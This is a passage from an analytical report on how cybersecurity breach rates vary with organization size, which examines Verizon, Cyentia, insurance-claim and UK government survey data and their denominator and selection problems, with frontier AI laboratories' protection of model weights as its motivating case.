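# Breach Rates and Security Maturity by Organization Size: What the Data Show and How Far They Apply to Frontier AI Laboratories

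## The question, the measures of size and the kinds of breach data

Research on breach rates by organization size asks whether larger organizations suffer more or fewer serious security compromises than smaller ones, and why. Insurers need an answer to set premiums, and companies need one to judge how much protection their growth will require. The question also matters to frontier laboratories, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, because they have to guard their model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

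Size could plausibly make an organization either harder or easier to breach. A bank with 50,000 staff can pay for a dedicated security team that watches the network day and night, while a dental practice usually has nobody in that role. But the bank also has 50,000 people who might open a malicious attachment, thousands of servers (including a few forgotten ones), and suppliers with their own logins. Security specialists use the term attack surface for all the systems, accounts, people and suppliers through which an attacker could get in. They call it sprawl when the attack surface grows beyond what the organization can inventory and maintain. A larger organization has more defenders, but it also has more to defend and is probably a more tempting target. We need data to find out which of these grows fastest with size.

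### Three meanings of "more at risk"

People disagree about size partly because they are answering questions about three different risks. The risk per organization is the chance that a given company has a breach this year. The risk per unit of size is the number of breaches per employee or per dollar of revenue. The risk to a particular asset, such as a customer database or a secret design, is the chance that an attacker gets hold of it.

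An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. There are 100 small firms with 100 employees each and 100 large firms with 10,000 each. Every firm keeps one valuable design file and has at most one breach in the year.

| | 100 small firms | 100 large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Total employees | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Breaches in the year | 2 | 20 |
| Breaches per firm | 2% | 20% |
| Breaches per 10,000 employees | 2 | 0.2 |
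| Breaches that reach the design file | 1 | 1 |
| Risk to a given firm's file | 1% | 1% |

Larger organizations have ten times as many breaches per organization as smaller ones, but a tenth as many per employee. The risk to the design file is the same regardless of the organization's size.

The first two results differ only in the denominator, the population by which one divides a count to get a rate. An incident rate usually means the number of incidents in a period divided by the number of organizations that could have had one. In the example, size rises a hundredfold while the risk per firm rises tenfold. This relation can be written as "risk is proportional to size to the power b", where b is called the scaling exponent. Here b is 0.5, since the square root of 100 is 10. Any exponent between 0 and 1 produces the same apparent contradiction, because risk per firm then rises with size while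 risk per employee falls.

The result for the file needs one more piece of information, which is the share of breaches that get as far as the asset:

risk to the asset = chance of a breach × share of breaches that reach the asset

This is 20% × 5% for the large firms and 2% × 50% for the small ones, so both come to 1%. A large firm might keep the file on an isolated system that few staff can access, while a small one keeps it on a shared drive with everything else. The reverse could just as easily be true. A breach rate, however carefully measured, gives only the first factor.

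The right question depends on the decision. An insurer pricing one policy needs to know the risk per organization. Someone deciding whether 100 small clinics would be safer as one hospital group needs to know the risk per unit of size. With the invented figures, the expected number of breaches a year is 2 for the clinics together and 0.2 for the merged group, if the group behaves like existing organizations of its new size. Each breach of the group might expose far more patients, however. A laboratory worried about its model weights needs to know the risk to that specific asset.

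### Incidents, breaches and serious compromises

The most widely used definitions come from an annual study of security cases by the US telecommunications company Verizon. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which data are confirmed to have reached an unauthorized party, not just potentially exposed. If attackers flood a shop's website with traffic until it stops working, the shop has had an incident but usually not a breach.

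In this report, a serious compromise is a breach that causes a large loss or exposes one of the organization's most valuable assets. Either condition is enough. In 2025, according to Verizon, a state-backed attacker gained long-term access to the development environment of F5, a maker of networking products, and took source code and details of undisclosed vulnerabilities. That breach qualifies because of the assets exposed, regardless of how much money F5 lost. A ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in the same year stopped production for five weeks and did £1.9 billion of damage. The stoppage makes the attack an incident, but it counts as a breach, and therefore as a serious compromise, only if someone unauthorized also obtained data.

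An insider incident is one that somebody with authorized access causes through malice or carelessness. Some surveys also count incidents in which outsiders log in with stolen credentials, which can change the totals substantially.

Dwell time is the time between an attacker's entry and the victim's discovery of it. In the 2025 investigations covered by the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage cases. Intrusions using one particular stealthy backdoor averaged 393 days, but the logs that would show how the attacker got in are commonly kept for only 90 days. Long dwell times make annual counts less precise, because a break-in in one year may not be discovered until the next. Dwell time also cannot be measured for intrusions that remain undiscovered.

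Security maturity describes how complete, consistent and tested an organization's security practices are. Assessors usually score it against a framework, a published list of practices with levels of attainment. The score measures what an organization does, not whether those practices prevent breaches. In *SoK*, a review of research on quantifying cyber risk, Woods and Böhme treat the factors behind cyber harm as latent, meaning that researchers cannot observe them directly and have to infer them from indicators. They warn that simple statistical relationships between such quantities can be spurious. Organization size is an obvious possible cause of a spurious relationship. If large firms attract more attacks and also buy more security, a plain comparison would find more breaches where there is more security, even if every purchase had helped.

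### Headcount, revenue and market value

"Large" also needs a definition, which could be based on headcount, revenue or market value. Headcount tracks the human part of the attack surface fairly closely, since each employee usually has an account, a mailbox and a laptop, but it leaves out contractors and automated systems. Revenue is a better guide to what a firm can spend on defence or pay in ransom, and insurers already have the figure. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) describes premium schedules that set a base rate by revenue band, then adjust it for industry and coverage. Market value, the total price of a company's shares, includes investors' expectations of growth, so it may better reflect the value of what a thief of trade secrets is after. But it moves with the stock market, and a private company has no quoted value.

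The three measures can place the same company in different size classes. Texas Pacific Land Corporation owns about 882,000 acres of Texas, collects oil and gas royalties and sells water to drillers. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, it ended the year with 114 full-time employees. Its revenue was about $798 million, and in mid-2025 the shares held by outside investors were worth about $20 billion. The company is small by headcount, but its revenue is more than three times the $250 million above which Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), a study of insurance claims, classes a business as a large enterprise.

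Suppose this landowner had one breach in a year, and so did an invented retailer with the same revenue but 4,000 employees. Their rates per dollar of revenue would be identical. Per thousand employees, the landowner's rate would be 8.8 and the retailer's 0.25, a 35-fold difference that comes entirely from the choice of measure.

Such a gap is extreme, but the problem is general. Dang and Li (2013), in *Measuring Firm Size in Empirical Corporate Finance*, looked at 100 finance papers and found that 87 used a single measure of size: 49 used total assets, 20 market value, 16 sales and only 2 the number of employees. They then reran standard analyses in 20 areas of corporate finance with assets, sales and market value in turn. The three measures correlate strongly (between 0.77 and 0.92 on a logarithmic scale), and the estimated effect of size itself usually kept its sign. But in almost every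 area, the effects of some other variables changed sign or lost statistical significance. The same problem applies to security research. An analyst who wants to know whether security spending reduces breaches has to hold size constant, and the answer may depend on which measure of size the analyst uses.

Breach researchers often use whichever measure of size their data contain. Claims files hold revenue, while surveys of employers tend to use headcount. "Small business" may therefore refer to different populations in different sources, so the cut-offs need checking before anyone compares them.

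### Five kinds of data

**Pooled case collections** combine investigations from many organizations. The best known is Verizon's annual report, which has almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents, over 22,000 of them breaches, from November 2024 to October 2025. Because investigators have examined these cases, the collection is good at showing how attackers got in and what they did next. It cannot show how likely a breach is, because a case appears only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, and a contributor had a sufficiently detailed record of it. Verizon calls the result a "sample of convenience" and cautions that ransomware featuring in 48% of breaches does not mean an organization has a 48% chance of being hit. The large sample does not solve this problem. Verizon's margin of error for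 breaches, at best 0.9 percentage points, accounts for chance but not for selection bias, the distortion that arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones.

**Public-record databases** collect the breach disclosures that the law requires organizations to make. The *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), from the US nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, uses notices that companies file with state agencies and the federal health department. Anyone can check these records, and they go back many years. They also name the victim, so a researcher can look up its size and, with a census of firms, try to estimate a breach rate. Their weakness is incomplete coverage, since only 21 of the 36 states that require a report to an agency publish what they receive. Reporting thresholds also exclude small breaches, and small organizations with them. If a state requires reports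 only for breaches affecting 500 people or more, a clinic with 300 patients will not appear. One breach can also produce many filings. The 5,429 filings in the first half of 2026 came from 1,969 events, and the records do not give the cause for about a third of those events.

Even the number of people affected by a breach can be uncertain. After attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform used by thousands of schools, the confirmed counts in filings totaled about 18,400 people. Another filing repeated the attackers' claim of 275 million.

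Some companies add court papers, securities filings and freedom-of-information requests to the notices to record losses as well. One such database, Zywave's, is the main source for Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) and holds more than 150,000 incidents, according to *Cyentia’s Cyber Risk Data & Methodology*. Cyentia, a cyber-risk research firm, considers the loss record more complete for major events than for minor ones. This helps in studying serious cases but inflates the typical loss. Woods and colleagues cite three studies that found mean losses of $41 million to $66 million per event in operational-loss databases, which lean towards large companies. A comparable figure from a different proprietary dataset was less than a tenth of that. They also question how much a family-run shop can learn from the losses of a $300 billion energy firm, though excluding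 the largest companies shrinks an already small sample.

**Insurance claims** are useful because money has changed hands and an adjuster has examined the bill. An insurer also knows how many policies it has sold, so it could calculate the rate of claims per policy, although published studies may not include the number of policies. Verizon's claims study draws on about 70,000 US claims from 2019 to 2025, roughly 38,000 of them with recorded losses. Verizon estimated the full cost of each event by adding the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears) to what the insurer had paid or set aside. These figures still underestimate losses because policies exclude some harms, such as damage to reputation, and payment stops at the policy limit, although only about 0.7% of claims reached it. The study excludes claims on which the insurer paid and reserved nothing, because the only thing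 known about those losses is that they fell below the deductible. It also has no data on firms without cyber insurance. If large firms accept larger deductibles, more of their small losses will be excluded, which would make their remaining claims more severe than their typical losses.

**Surveys** are the only one of the five kinds of data that can begin with a random sample of all organizations, including those where nothing happened. For its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) questioned 2,112 businesses, along with charities and educational institutions, and weighted the business answers to match the national population, so the denominator is known. But respondents can report only what they have detected, many do not track their costs, and DSIT acknowledges that badly hit organizations may be less willing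 to take part. The survey also asks about "breaches or attacks", a far wider category than breaches as defined above. DSIT tries to exclude attacks that software stopped from its count of cyber crimes, but not from this wider category. Micro and small businesses make up 97% of UK businesses with employees, so a survey has to include extra medium and large ones to provide much information about them, and even then it will catch few of the rare, severe cases.

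**Outside-in security ratings** are scores that companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard give an organization based on what they can observe from the internet without its cooperation, such as out-of-date software on a public server or traffic from an infected machine. The scores can be updated continually, and they cover organizations with and without known breaches, which gives researchers the comparison group that case collections lack. But a rating indicates exposure and does not count breaches. It reveals little about internal security, such as whether staff check each other's access or whether the most valuable files sit on a separate network. The rater also has to work out which internet addresses belong to the organization. This is easy for a company with one office but partly guesswork for a conglomerate with eighty subsidiaries, so the error in the score may grow with size.

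## Turning breach counts into rates for small and large organizations

The best-known breach counts by size come from Verizon, whose 2026 report separates small and large victims at 1,000 employees. Two-thirds of the breaches have no recorded victim size.

| Size of victim | Incidents | Breaches | Breaches per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 employees | 7,257 | 7,153 | 99 |
| More than 1,000 employees | 528 | 466 | 88 |
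| Unknown | 24,076 | 15,006 | 62 |
| Total | 31,861 | 22,625 | 71 |

In Verizon's data, small and medium-sized businesses (SMBs), defined as organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, account for 94% of breaches and about 96% of ransomware victims where the organization's size is known. Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds* presents the 96% as evidence that small businesses are especially vulnerable.

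That conclusion does not follow, because Verizon's 96% is the share of victims that were small businesses. Measuring vulnerability requires a rate, which is the fraction of all small businesses that became victims. Since most businesses are small, they would make up most victims even if attackers picked companies at random.

### Dividing by the number of firms

Verizon's table does not have a denominator. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026) puts the number of US firms with 1 to 499 employees at 5.58 million in 2023. Larger firms bring the total to roughly 5.6 million. Assume for illustration that 10,000 of these have more than 1,000 employees, or 0.18% of the total. The over-representation of large organizations is then:

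share of breaches ÷ share of firms = 6.1% ÷ 0.18% ≈ 34

Small organizations come out at 0.94, so a large organization has about 36 times as many recorded breaches as a small one. If size made no difference, SMBs would be 99.8% of ransomware victims. They are 96%, so they are under-represented, while large organizations, with 4% of the victims, are over-represented about 22-fold.

The populations in this example don't match, because Verizon's cases come from 145 countries and include government agencies, while the denominator covers only US firms. The result also depends heavily on the assumed number of large firms. It would be 68 with 5,000 firms and 17 with 20,000. A real estimate would require a count of firms by employment size, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 SUSB Annual Data Tables by Establishment Industry* includes.

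Insurance data can mislead in the same way. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* sorts 10,402 claims by the policyholder's revenue. Organizations with less than $50 million in revenue made 41% of the claims, those with $2 billion to $10 billion made 2%, and those with more than $10 billion made a share that rounds to zero. Another 32% came from organizations of unknown size. There are very few giant companies, so their small share of claims does not show that they are safe. Calculating claim rates would require the number of policies in each revenue band, which is missing here.

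### Missing sizes and missing breaches

According to its methodology appendix, Verizon treats "unknown" as "unmeasured" and leaves such cases out of its sample sizes, so the percentages by size rest on only a third of the breaches. Large organizations would account for 2% of all breaches if all 15,006 victims of unknown size were small, and 68% if they were all large. With the firm counts assumed above, large organizations could be over-represented by anywhere from about 12-fold to about 380-fold. Even the lower end is well above 1, so the missing sizes alone cannot reverse the result.

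Breaches that never reached Verizon are a harder problem. The relation is:

observed ratio = true ratio × (fraction of large organizations' breaches recorded ÷ fraction of small organizations' breaches recorded)

"Recorded" here means that the breach entered the collection with the victim's size attached. Suppose 1 in 20 breaches at large organizations were recorded, and 1 in 100 at small ones. The true difference would then be about 7-fold, rather than the observed 36-fold. If the fractions were reversed, the true difference would be 180-fold. Verizon cannot know these fractions.

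The share of breaches with no recorded size also varies by industry. It is 15% in wholesale trade and 93% in public administration. Large organizations make up 2% of the breaches of known size in wholesale trade but 23% in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. So the overall figure of 6% partly reflects which industries recorded size more often. Comparing sizes within each industry would not easily fix this, because Verizon's rule is not to give counts or percentages for samples of fewer than 30, and only 5 of the 20 industries have at least 30 breaches at large organizations.

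### Why the SMB cases are unusual

The SMB breaches in the collection look strangely uniform. Verizon attributes 100% of them to outsiders and 100% to financial motives. Across the whole dataset, 13% of breaches have an espionage motive. Insiders, including employees who make mistakes, are involved in 12% of breaches in North America and 20% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

If SMBs had the same mix of motives as everyone else, about 930 of their 7,153 breaches would be espionage. A rounded 100% allows only about 36 exceptions. Verizon leaves out cases with an unknown motive, so both numbers may be somewhat lower. Thousands of small organizations are unlikely to have had almost no spies and almost no employees who sent a file to the wrong person. More likely, the cases with a known size are an unusual subset.

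Other figures in the report support this. Nearly every SMB incident is a confirmed breach, compared with 62% of incidents involving victims of unknown size. The stolen data are labeled "Internal" in 97% of SMB cases, and Verizon says this label is common in ransomware cases where nobody is sure what the attackers took. These look like cases from one or a few sources that mostly record extortion. Extortion groups often publish their victims' names, which would let a researcher look up the headcount. But Verizon tells contributors to remove anything that could identify a victim, so data from a confidential spying investigation might easily arrive without a headcount.

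The appendix describes some of the underlying selection bias. Publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter the collection than classified ones, and ransomware may be overrepresented because so many samples are available.

The collection therefore cannot be used to compare espionage by size, even though espionage cases are the most relevant ones for anyone protecting secrets rather than customer records. If 13% of all 22,625 breaches were espionage, there would be about 2,940 such cases. Only 466 breaches were at organizations known to be large, so even if all of these were espionage, almost 2,500 espionage cases would have a victim of unknown size.

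### Cyentia's multiples by revenue

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) includes the denominator missing from Verizon's table, the number of firms in each size group. The study sorts the victims of incidents from 2008 to 2024 in Zywave's database into six revenue tiers. It then compares the number of incidents in each tier with the number of firms, using counts from the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet. The incidents include outages as well as breaches.

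Before this adjustment, firms with less than $100 million in revenue have the largest share of incidents, and their share is growing, but the adjustment reverses the order. The table gives Cyentia's multiples for the start and end of the period, and another measure from the study's appendix.

| Annual revenue | Multiple, about 2009 | Multiple, 2024 | Relative probability of an incident (appendix) |
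|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 17 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 110 | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 530 | 77 | 2.49 |
| Over $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 | 3.46 |

Cyentia's explanation of the multiples is confusing because it can't be literally true. It describes the top tier as having "620 times more incidents than the number of megacorporations in this segment", which would mean 620 incidents per company in a year. But Cyentia counts only about 3,000 incidents a quarter, or 12,000 a year, for organizations of every size. Twenty companies with 620 incidents each would exceed that total, and the United States alone has more than twenty companies with over $100 billion in revenue. The literal reading also fails for the bottom tier, because a million firms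 with 0.53 incidents each would have 530,000 a year.

The multiples make sense if they compare shares:

multiple = share of incidents ÷ share of firms = incident rate in the tier ÷ incident rate among all firms

The Cyentia Institute did this calculation in an earlier edition of its *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020). The Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, made up less than 0.08% of US firms but had 20% of the incidents. Cyentia described this as 250 times more than one would expect from the number of companies (20 / 0.08 = 250).

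So a giant company has 620 times the incident rate of an average firm, and about 1,170 times (620 ÷ 0.53) the rate of a firm in the lowest tier.

A rough conversion into annual rates gives believable numbers. In the sample for the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022), 74% of organizations were in the United States. If the same fraction applies to the 12,000 incidents a year, about 8,900 are American, or 0.16 a year per 100 firms across 5.6 million firms. Multiplying this average by 620 gives about one publicly known incident a year for each giant company, and multiplying it by 0.53 gives one a year for about every 1,200 of the smallest firms. This only checks the order of magnitude, because Dun & Bradstreet's count of firms will differ from the Census Bureau's.

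The choice of which firms to count greatly affects how over-represented large companies appear, even if the companies and their security stay the same. The 0.08% in the 2020 edition implies a total of at least 1.25 million US firms, and Cyentia had excluded firms with less than $1 million in revenue from its rates. With 5.6 million firms in the denominator, the Fortune 1000 would be 0.018% of firms, and the same 20% of incidents would make them over-represented about 1,100-fold instead of 250-fold.

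Breach rates also depend on what counts as one organization. The U.S. Census Bureau treats a firm as everything under the same owner, and an establishment as a single physical location. A chain with 1,000 shops is therefore one firm, and incidents at any of its shops can count toward that firm's total. Cyentia found an unusually high rate in the "management" sector, which consists mainly of holding companies, and suspects that the database assigns them incidents that happened at their subsidiaries. If so, part of the high rate for giant companies comes from combining the incidents of many smaller businesses under one name.

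The 2024 figures are somewhat less reliable because incidents can take months or years to become public. Recorded incidents appeared to drop in the last quarter of 2024, but Cyentia found more than 3,500 for that quarter in a news-based source. If incidents at famous companies become public sooner, the latest multiple for the top tier is somewhat too high.

### Two denominators for the same incidents

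In the appendix column of the table above, a company in the top tier is only 5.8 times as likely to have an incident as one in the bottom tier, compared with 1,170 times for the multiples. Part of the difference arises because the appendix uses the chance of having at least one incident. This treats a company with five incidents the same as a company with one, and giant companies have far more repeat incidents. Most of the difference arises because Cyentia calculates the appendix probabilities by dividing by the firms already in the incident database, all of which have had at least one known incident.

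In 2022 the Cyentia Institute published estimates with both denominators, based on 77,000 incidents at 35,000 organizations from 2012 to 2021. It left out firms with less than $10 million in revenue because the data were too poor.

| Annual revenue | Yearly chance of an incident, all registered US firms | Yearly chance, firms in the database | Implied share of firms in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
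| $10 million to $100 million | 0.46% | 11.53% | 4% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.18% | 12.95% | 17% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 6.56% | 17.04% | 38% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 14.20% | 21.93% | 65% |
| Over $100 billion | 29.30% | 29.33% | about 100% |

For the smallest firms in the table, the two estimates differ by a factor of 25. For the largest they are practically the same. The last column, which is not in the study, explains why. It follows from a simple identity:

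chance among all firms = share of firms in the database × chance among firms in the database

Restricting the calculation to companies that have had a publicly known incident removes almost none of the giant companies, since practically all of them have had one, but it removes about 96% of firms with $10 million to $100 million in revenue. With this restriction, the apparent effect of size shrinks from 64-fold to 2.5-fold.

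The estimates based on the database also have a built-in minimum. A firm with exactly one incident in ten years has averaged a 10% chance per year, and 78% of the firms in the sample had exactly one. The 11.53% for the smallest tier is therefore barely above the lowest number the method could have produced, and we can learn very little from it about an ordinary small firm's annual risk.

The model behind these estimates shows the same effect. Cyentia counted each firm's incidents in overlapping 12-month windows and fitted a Poisson log-normal distribution. In this model, each firm has its own underlying incident rate, and its yearly count varies randomly around that rate. The logarithms of the underlying rates follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the average rate across firms is e^(μ + σ²/2). For firms in the database, Cyentia's parameters are μ = −2.28 and σ = 0.87,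 which give an average of 0.149 incidents a year. For all registered US firms, they are μ = −6.39 and σ = 1.78, which give 0.0082. The first average is 18 times the second, although both come from largely the same incidents.

Cyentia calls the two sets of estimates a lower and an upper bound and expects the true rates to lie between them. The lower bound divides by all registered firms, including many that hardly use computers or have no duty to disclose incidents. The upper bound divides only by past victims, which leaves out every firm that was secure or lucky enough to avoid a known incident. The lower-bound rates probably exaggerate the gap between small and large firms, because small firms' incidents are less likely to become public, while the upper-bound rates compress it. The true ratio between the top and bottom tiers of this table is therefore probably between 2.5 and 64.

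In 2025 the Cyentia Institute stopped publishing the lower set and kept only the higher one, which it considers more suitable for cautious risk management. Its estimate that a "typical" organization has a 9.3% chance of an incident in the next year therefore describes organizations that already have an incident on record. It may not apply to a small company that has never had one.

### Companies with a known population

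The Fortune 1000 avoids some of these problems, because the list fixes the denominator and incidents at such companies are more likely to become public. In 2020 the Cyentia Institute found that over 60% of them had at least one known incident in a decade, and about 25% in an average 12-month period. Within the list, the yearly chance rose steadily with revenue rank:

| Rank by revenue | Yearly chance of at least one incident |
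|---|---|
| 1–250 | 45.5% |
| 251–500 | 25.4% |
| 501–750 | 16.7% |
| 751–1,000 | 10.5% |

The top group had more than four times the breach rate of the bottom group. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the comparison with tiny firms, since all of these companies are large enough to attract lawsuits and press coverage. It is still not free of bias, because even among large companies, the most famous probably get the closest attention. Cyentia also applied the 2019 list to the whole decade, so some companies that were much smaller in 2010 count as Fortune 1000 members throughout.

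The same edition gives rates for all US firms with at least $1 million in revenue, but its chart and text disagree. According to the chart, the yearly chance is 0.06% for firms with $1 million to $10 million, 11.65% for those with $1 billion to $10 billion and 89% for those above $100 billion. The text gives 9.6% for the middle group and just over 75% for the top one. Claims Journal, an insurance news outlet, reported the figures from the text.

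Cyentia suggests in a footnote that large firms might be no more likely to have an incident, just far more likely to have it become public. Its figures for government suggest how strong such an effect can be. Public bodies had a yearly rate of 5.43%, while no other sector reached 1%, and Cyentia thinks stricter reporting rules are a more likely reason than worse security. If disclosure rules can make one sector's measured rate more than six times another's, they could also explain a good part of the gap between small and large organizations, though probably not a thousandfold gap.

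### Changes since 2008

The 2025 study also shows the gap between large and small firms narrowing. Around 2009, the top tier had 15,000 times the incident rate of the bottom tier, and by 2024 the ratio had fallen to 1,170. In Cyentia's model, the yearly chance of an incident has fallen for the largest firms and more than doubled for smaller ones.

The size of the change is unclear because the study is inconsistent. The fall for companies above $100 billion is 50% in the summary of key findings but a third in the main text. The summary also applies the doubling to firms with less than $1 billion in revenue, while the main text applies it to firms with less than $100 million. The direction is the same in both places, but neither set of figures is reliable enough to use in a forecast.

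Changes in method are another reason to be careful with the fall. Between the 2020 and 2022 editions, the estimate for companies above $100 billion, with all US firms as the denominator, went from 89% (or 75%) to 29%. The periods covered by the two editions mostly overlap, so the companies cannot have become that much safer. Cyentia had changed its statistical method and removed incidents that were purely about privacy, such as those involving telephone privacy. These changes moved the estimate for this tier by more than the whole trend since 2008.

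The multiples do not clearly show a fall in absolute terms either. They measure each tier against the average firm, and that average has risen, as recorded incidents rose from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000. If the number of firms had stayed the same, incidents per giant company would have risen by about 15%, and incidents per firm in the lowest tier almost 15-fold. The rise among giant companies could be consistent with a lower chance of having any incident if repeat incidents had become concentrated in fewer of them. It could also result from the different denominators.

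Both measures show that recorded incidents have grown much faster among small firms than large ones. Cyentia says its data cannot explain why, but suggests that criminals may have moved towards attacking many easy targets, that small firms may have adopted technology faster than they could defend it, and that large companies may have benefited from bigger budgets and stricter regulation.

Increased disclosure is an equally plausible cause. Cyentia credits new breach-notification laws with part of the early rise in recorded incidents, and thinks later rules brought many minor data losses into the public record. Such laws would add more small firms than large ones to the record, because incidents at giant companies were already hard to hide. Some of the doubling may therefore come from incidents that would also have happened in 2008 but would not have become public.

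The 2025 study remains the Cyentia Institute's latest source for incident rates across organizations of all sizes. The institute also lists a 2026 "Xtreme" edition, but it covers only the costliest 5% of incidents from the previous five years.

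## Surveys of all organizations, and the incidents that go unnoticed or unreported

A random-sample survey avoids uncertain denominators and missing sizes, because the surveyors draw firms of known size from a list of the whole population. But a firm can report only the incidents it noticed. If large firms notice a greater share of their incidents than small ones, the surveyed rate will rise with size even if the true rates are equal.

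### How the UK survey works

The UK government's annual survey sorts businesses into micro (1 to 9 employees), small (10 to 49), medium (50 to 249) and large (250 or more). For the 2025/2026 edition, DSIT and its contractor Ipsos drew about 60,000 businesses at random from a commercial directory and tried to contact 29,240 of them. Interviewers called each business repeatedly, sometimes seven times or more, and asked for the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security. The survey counted a company with multiple sites as one business. It excluded sole traders, businesses with no IT, and public bodies (apart from educational institutions, which DSIT analyzes separately).

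Because DSIT deliberately oversampled large businesses, the survey includes 155 of them. A proportional sample would have had about 20.

Only 7% of the businesses that Ipsos tried to contact completed an interview, or 13% after adjusting for unusable numbers and ineligible firms. The adjusted rate was 27% in the last survey before the pandemic. A low response rate does not necessarily bias the results, and DSIT cites research, mostly on consumer surveys, that often found only a weak correlation between response rates and bias. But the bias could be large if firms that had suffered breaches were less likely to take part.

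The wording of the main question matters even more. Interviewers read out a list of attack types and asked whether the business had experienced any of them over the past year, including any that did no harm. The list included phishing, which the questionnaire defines as staff receiving fraudulent emails or arriving at fraudulent websites, whether or not they engaged with them. A business can therefore answer yes even if an employee only received a fake invoice by email and deleted it.

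### What rises with size in the UK

In the 2025/2026 survey, 42% of micro, 46% of small, 65% of medium and 69% of large businesses reported at least one breach or attack. Large businesses were 1.6 times as likely as micro businesses to report one.

The rise is a single step at around 50 employees. DSIT's margins of error are about 3 percentage points for micro businesses, 5 for small, 6 for medium and 8 for large, so the four-point difference between micro and small businesses could easily be due to chance, as could the difference between medium and large. Charities, which DSIT sorts by income, show a steeper rise, from 22% of those with less than £100,000 a year to 57% of those with £500,000 or more.

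Of the businesses that reported a breach or attack, 88% reported phishing and 51% reported only phishing, so about 21% of all businesses reported another kind. The table compares the main types. Since 81% of UK businesses with employees are micro businesses, the figures for all businesses mostly describe very small ones.

| Reported in the last 12 months | All businesses | Medium | Large | Large ÷ all |
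|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% | 65% | 69% | 1.6 |
| Phishing | 38% | 60% | 63% | 1.7 |
| Impersonation of the business or its staff | 12% | 38% | 47% | 3.9 |
| Malware other than ransomware | 7% | 12% | 23% | 3.3 |
| Denial of service | 3% | 5% | 9% | 3 |
| Ransomware | 1% | 3% | 7% | 7 |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 41% | 48% | 2.5 |
| Any cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 4% | 6% | 2 |

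The gap is wider for ransomware than for phishing, but the sevenfold ratio is very imprecise. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 4 to 15, and 7% of the large businesses in the sample is only about 11 firms. The question also covers devices that attackers only targeted with ransomware, so an attempt that antivirus software blocked can count.

The last two rows use a stricter definition. DSIT counts malware and denial-of-service attacks as cyber crimes only if they got past the business's defences, and ransomware only if the attacker demanded money. Phishing counts if somebody engaged with the message or if it was aimed at that particular business, for example by naming a member of staff. By this definition, 17% of micro, 24% of small, 41% of medium and 48% of large businesses were victims, a steeper rise with size than for breaches and attacks in general. However, 93% of victims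 had experienced phishing crimes, and an email that named an employee could qualify even if nobody opened it.

Without phishing, the difference between large businesses and all businesses falls to about twofold. While 23% of large businesses reported malware, only 6% had any successful crime other than phishing. Most of the malware reports must therefore have concerned failed attempts, which a business needs monitoring to know about. Part of the threefold gap for malware probably reflects differences in record-keeping.

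The twofold figure is unstable. Among large businesses, the share with a non-phishing crime was 16% in 2023/2024, 15% in 2024/2025 and 6% in 2025/2026, while the share among all businesses stayed at 3% or 4%. The ratio fell from about 5 to 4 to 2, averaging a little under 4 over the three years. Large businesses may have improved that much, but each sample included fewer than 200 of them, so it would be unwise to rely on any one year.

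Of the businesses that reported an attack, 19% had a harmful outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. DSIT found no difference by size in this share in 2025/2026, although it was higher for medium and large businesses the year before. If 19% applies to every size, about 13% of all large businesses (69% × 19%) and 8% of all micro businesses (42% × 19%) had a harmful outcome. Under that assumption, the rate is higher for large businesses only because more of them reported an attack.

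One harmful outcome did differ by size. Among businesses that reported a breach or attack, 3% of the large ones lost assets, trade secrets or intellectual property, compared with less than 0.5% overall. This is the survey's closest measure of the theft of a company's most valuable information, but the 3% figure is based on about three respondents. A firm that never discovered such a theft would have answered no.

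The survey's results group very large companies with large ones, so a factory with 300 workers and a supermarket chain with 300,000 are in the same row of the table. The questionnaire has a band for 1,000 employees or more, but DSIT merges it with the 250-employee band because it does not analyze that group separately.

### Different definitions in other official surveys

Official surveys elsewhere define incidents differently. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, surveys enterprises with at least 10 employees and asks about incidents that had consequences, such as unavailable services, destroyed data or disclosed secrets. Its definition includes data lost through hardware or software failures and confidential data that employees disclosed by accident. In 2023, 21.5% of EU enterprises had an incident, according to EUbusiness' *21.5pct of EU enterprises had ICT security incidents in 2023*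 (2025). Finland had the highest share, at 42.2%. Finnish firms may be more likely to have incidents, but they may also be better at noticing them or more willing to report them.

*Cyber incidents caused by attacks from outside*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, is narrower and counts only attacks by outsiders that harmed the firm.

Suppose a firm with 20 employees lost some data when a hard disk failed, and its staff ignored 50 phishing emails. Eurostat would count the disk failure, DSIT would count the emails, and CBS would count neither. Comparing rates between these surveys is therefore pointless, but comparing firms of different sizes within one survey can still be useful, because every firm answered the same questions. The best-documented figures for comparing attacks with consequences by firm size come from Italy's central bank, which also tried to correct them for attacks that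 firms missed or concealed.

### From intrusion to statistic

An incident has to pass through several stages before it appears in a public count:

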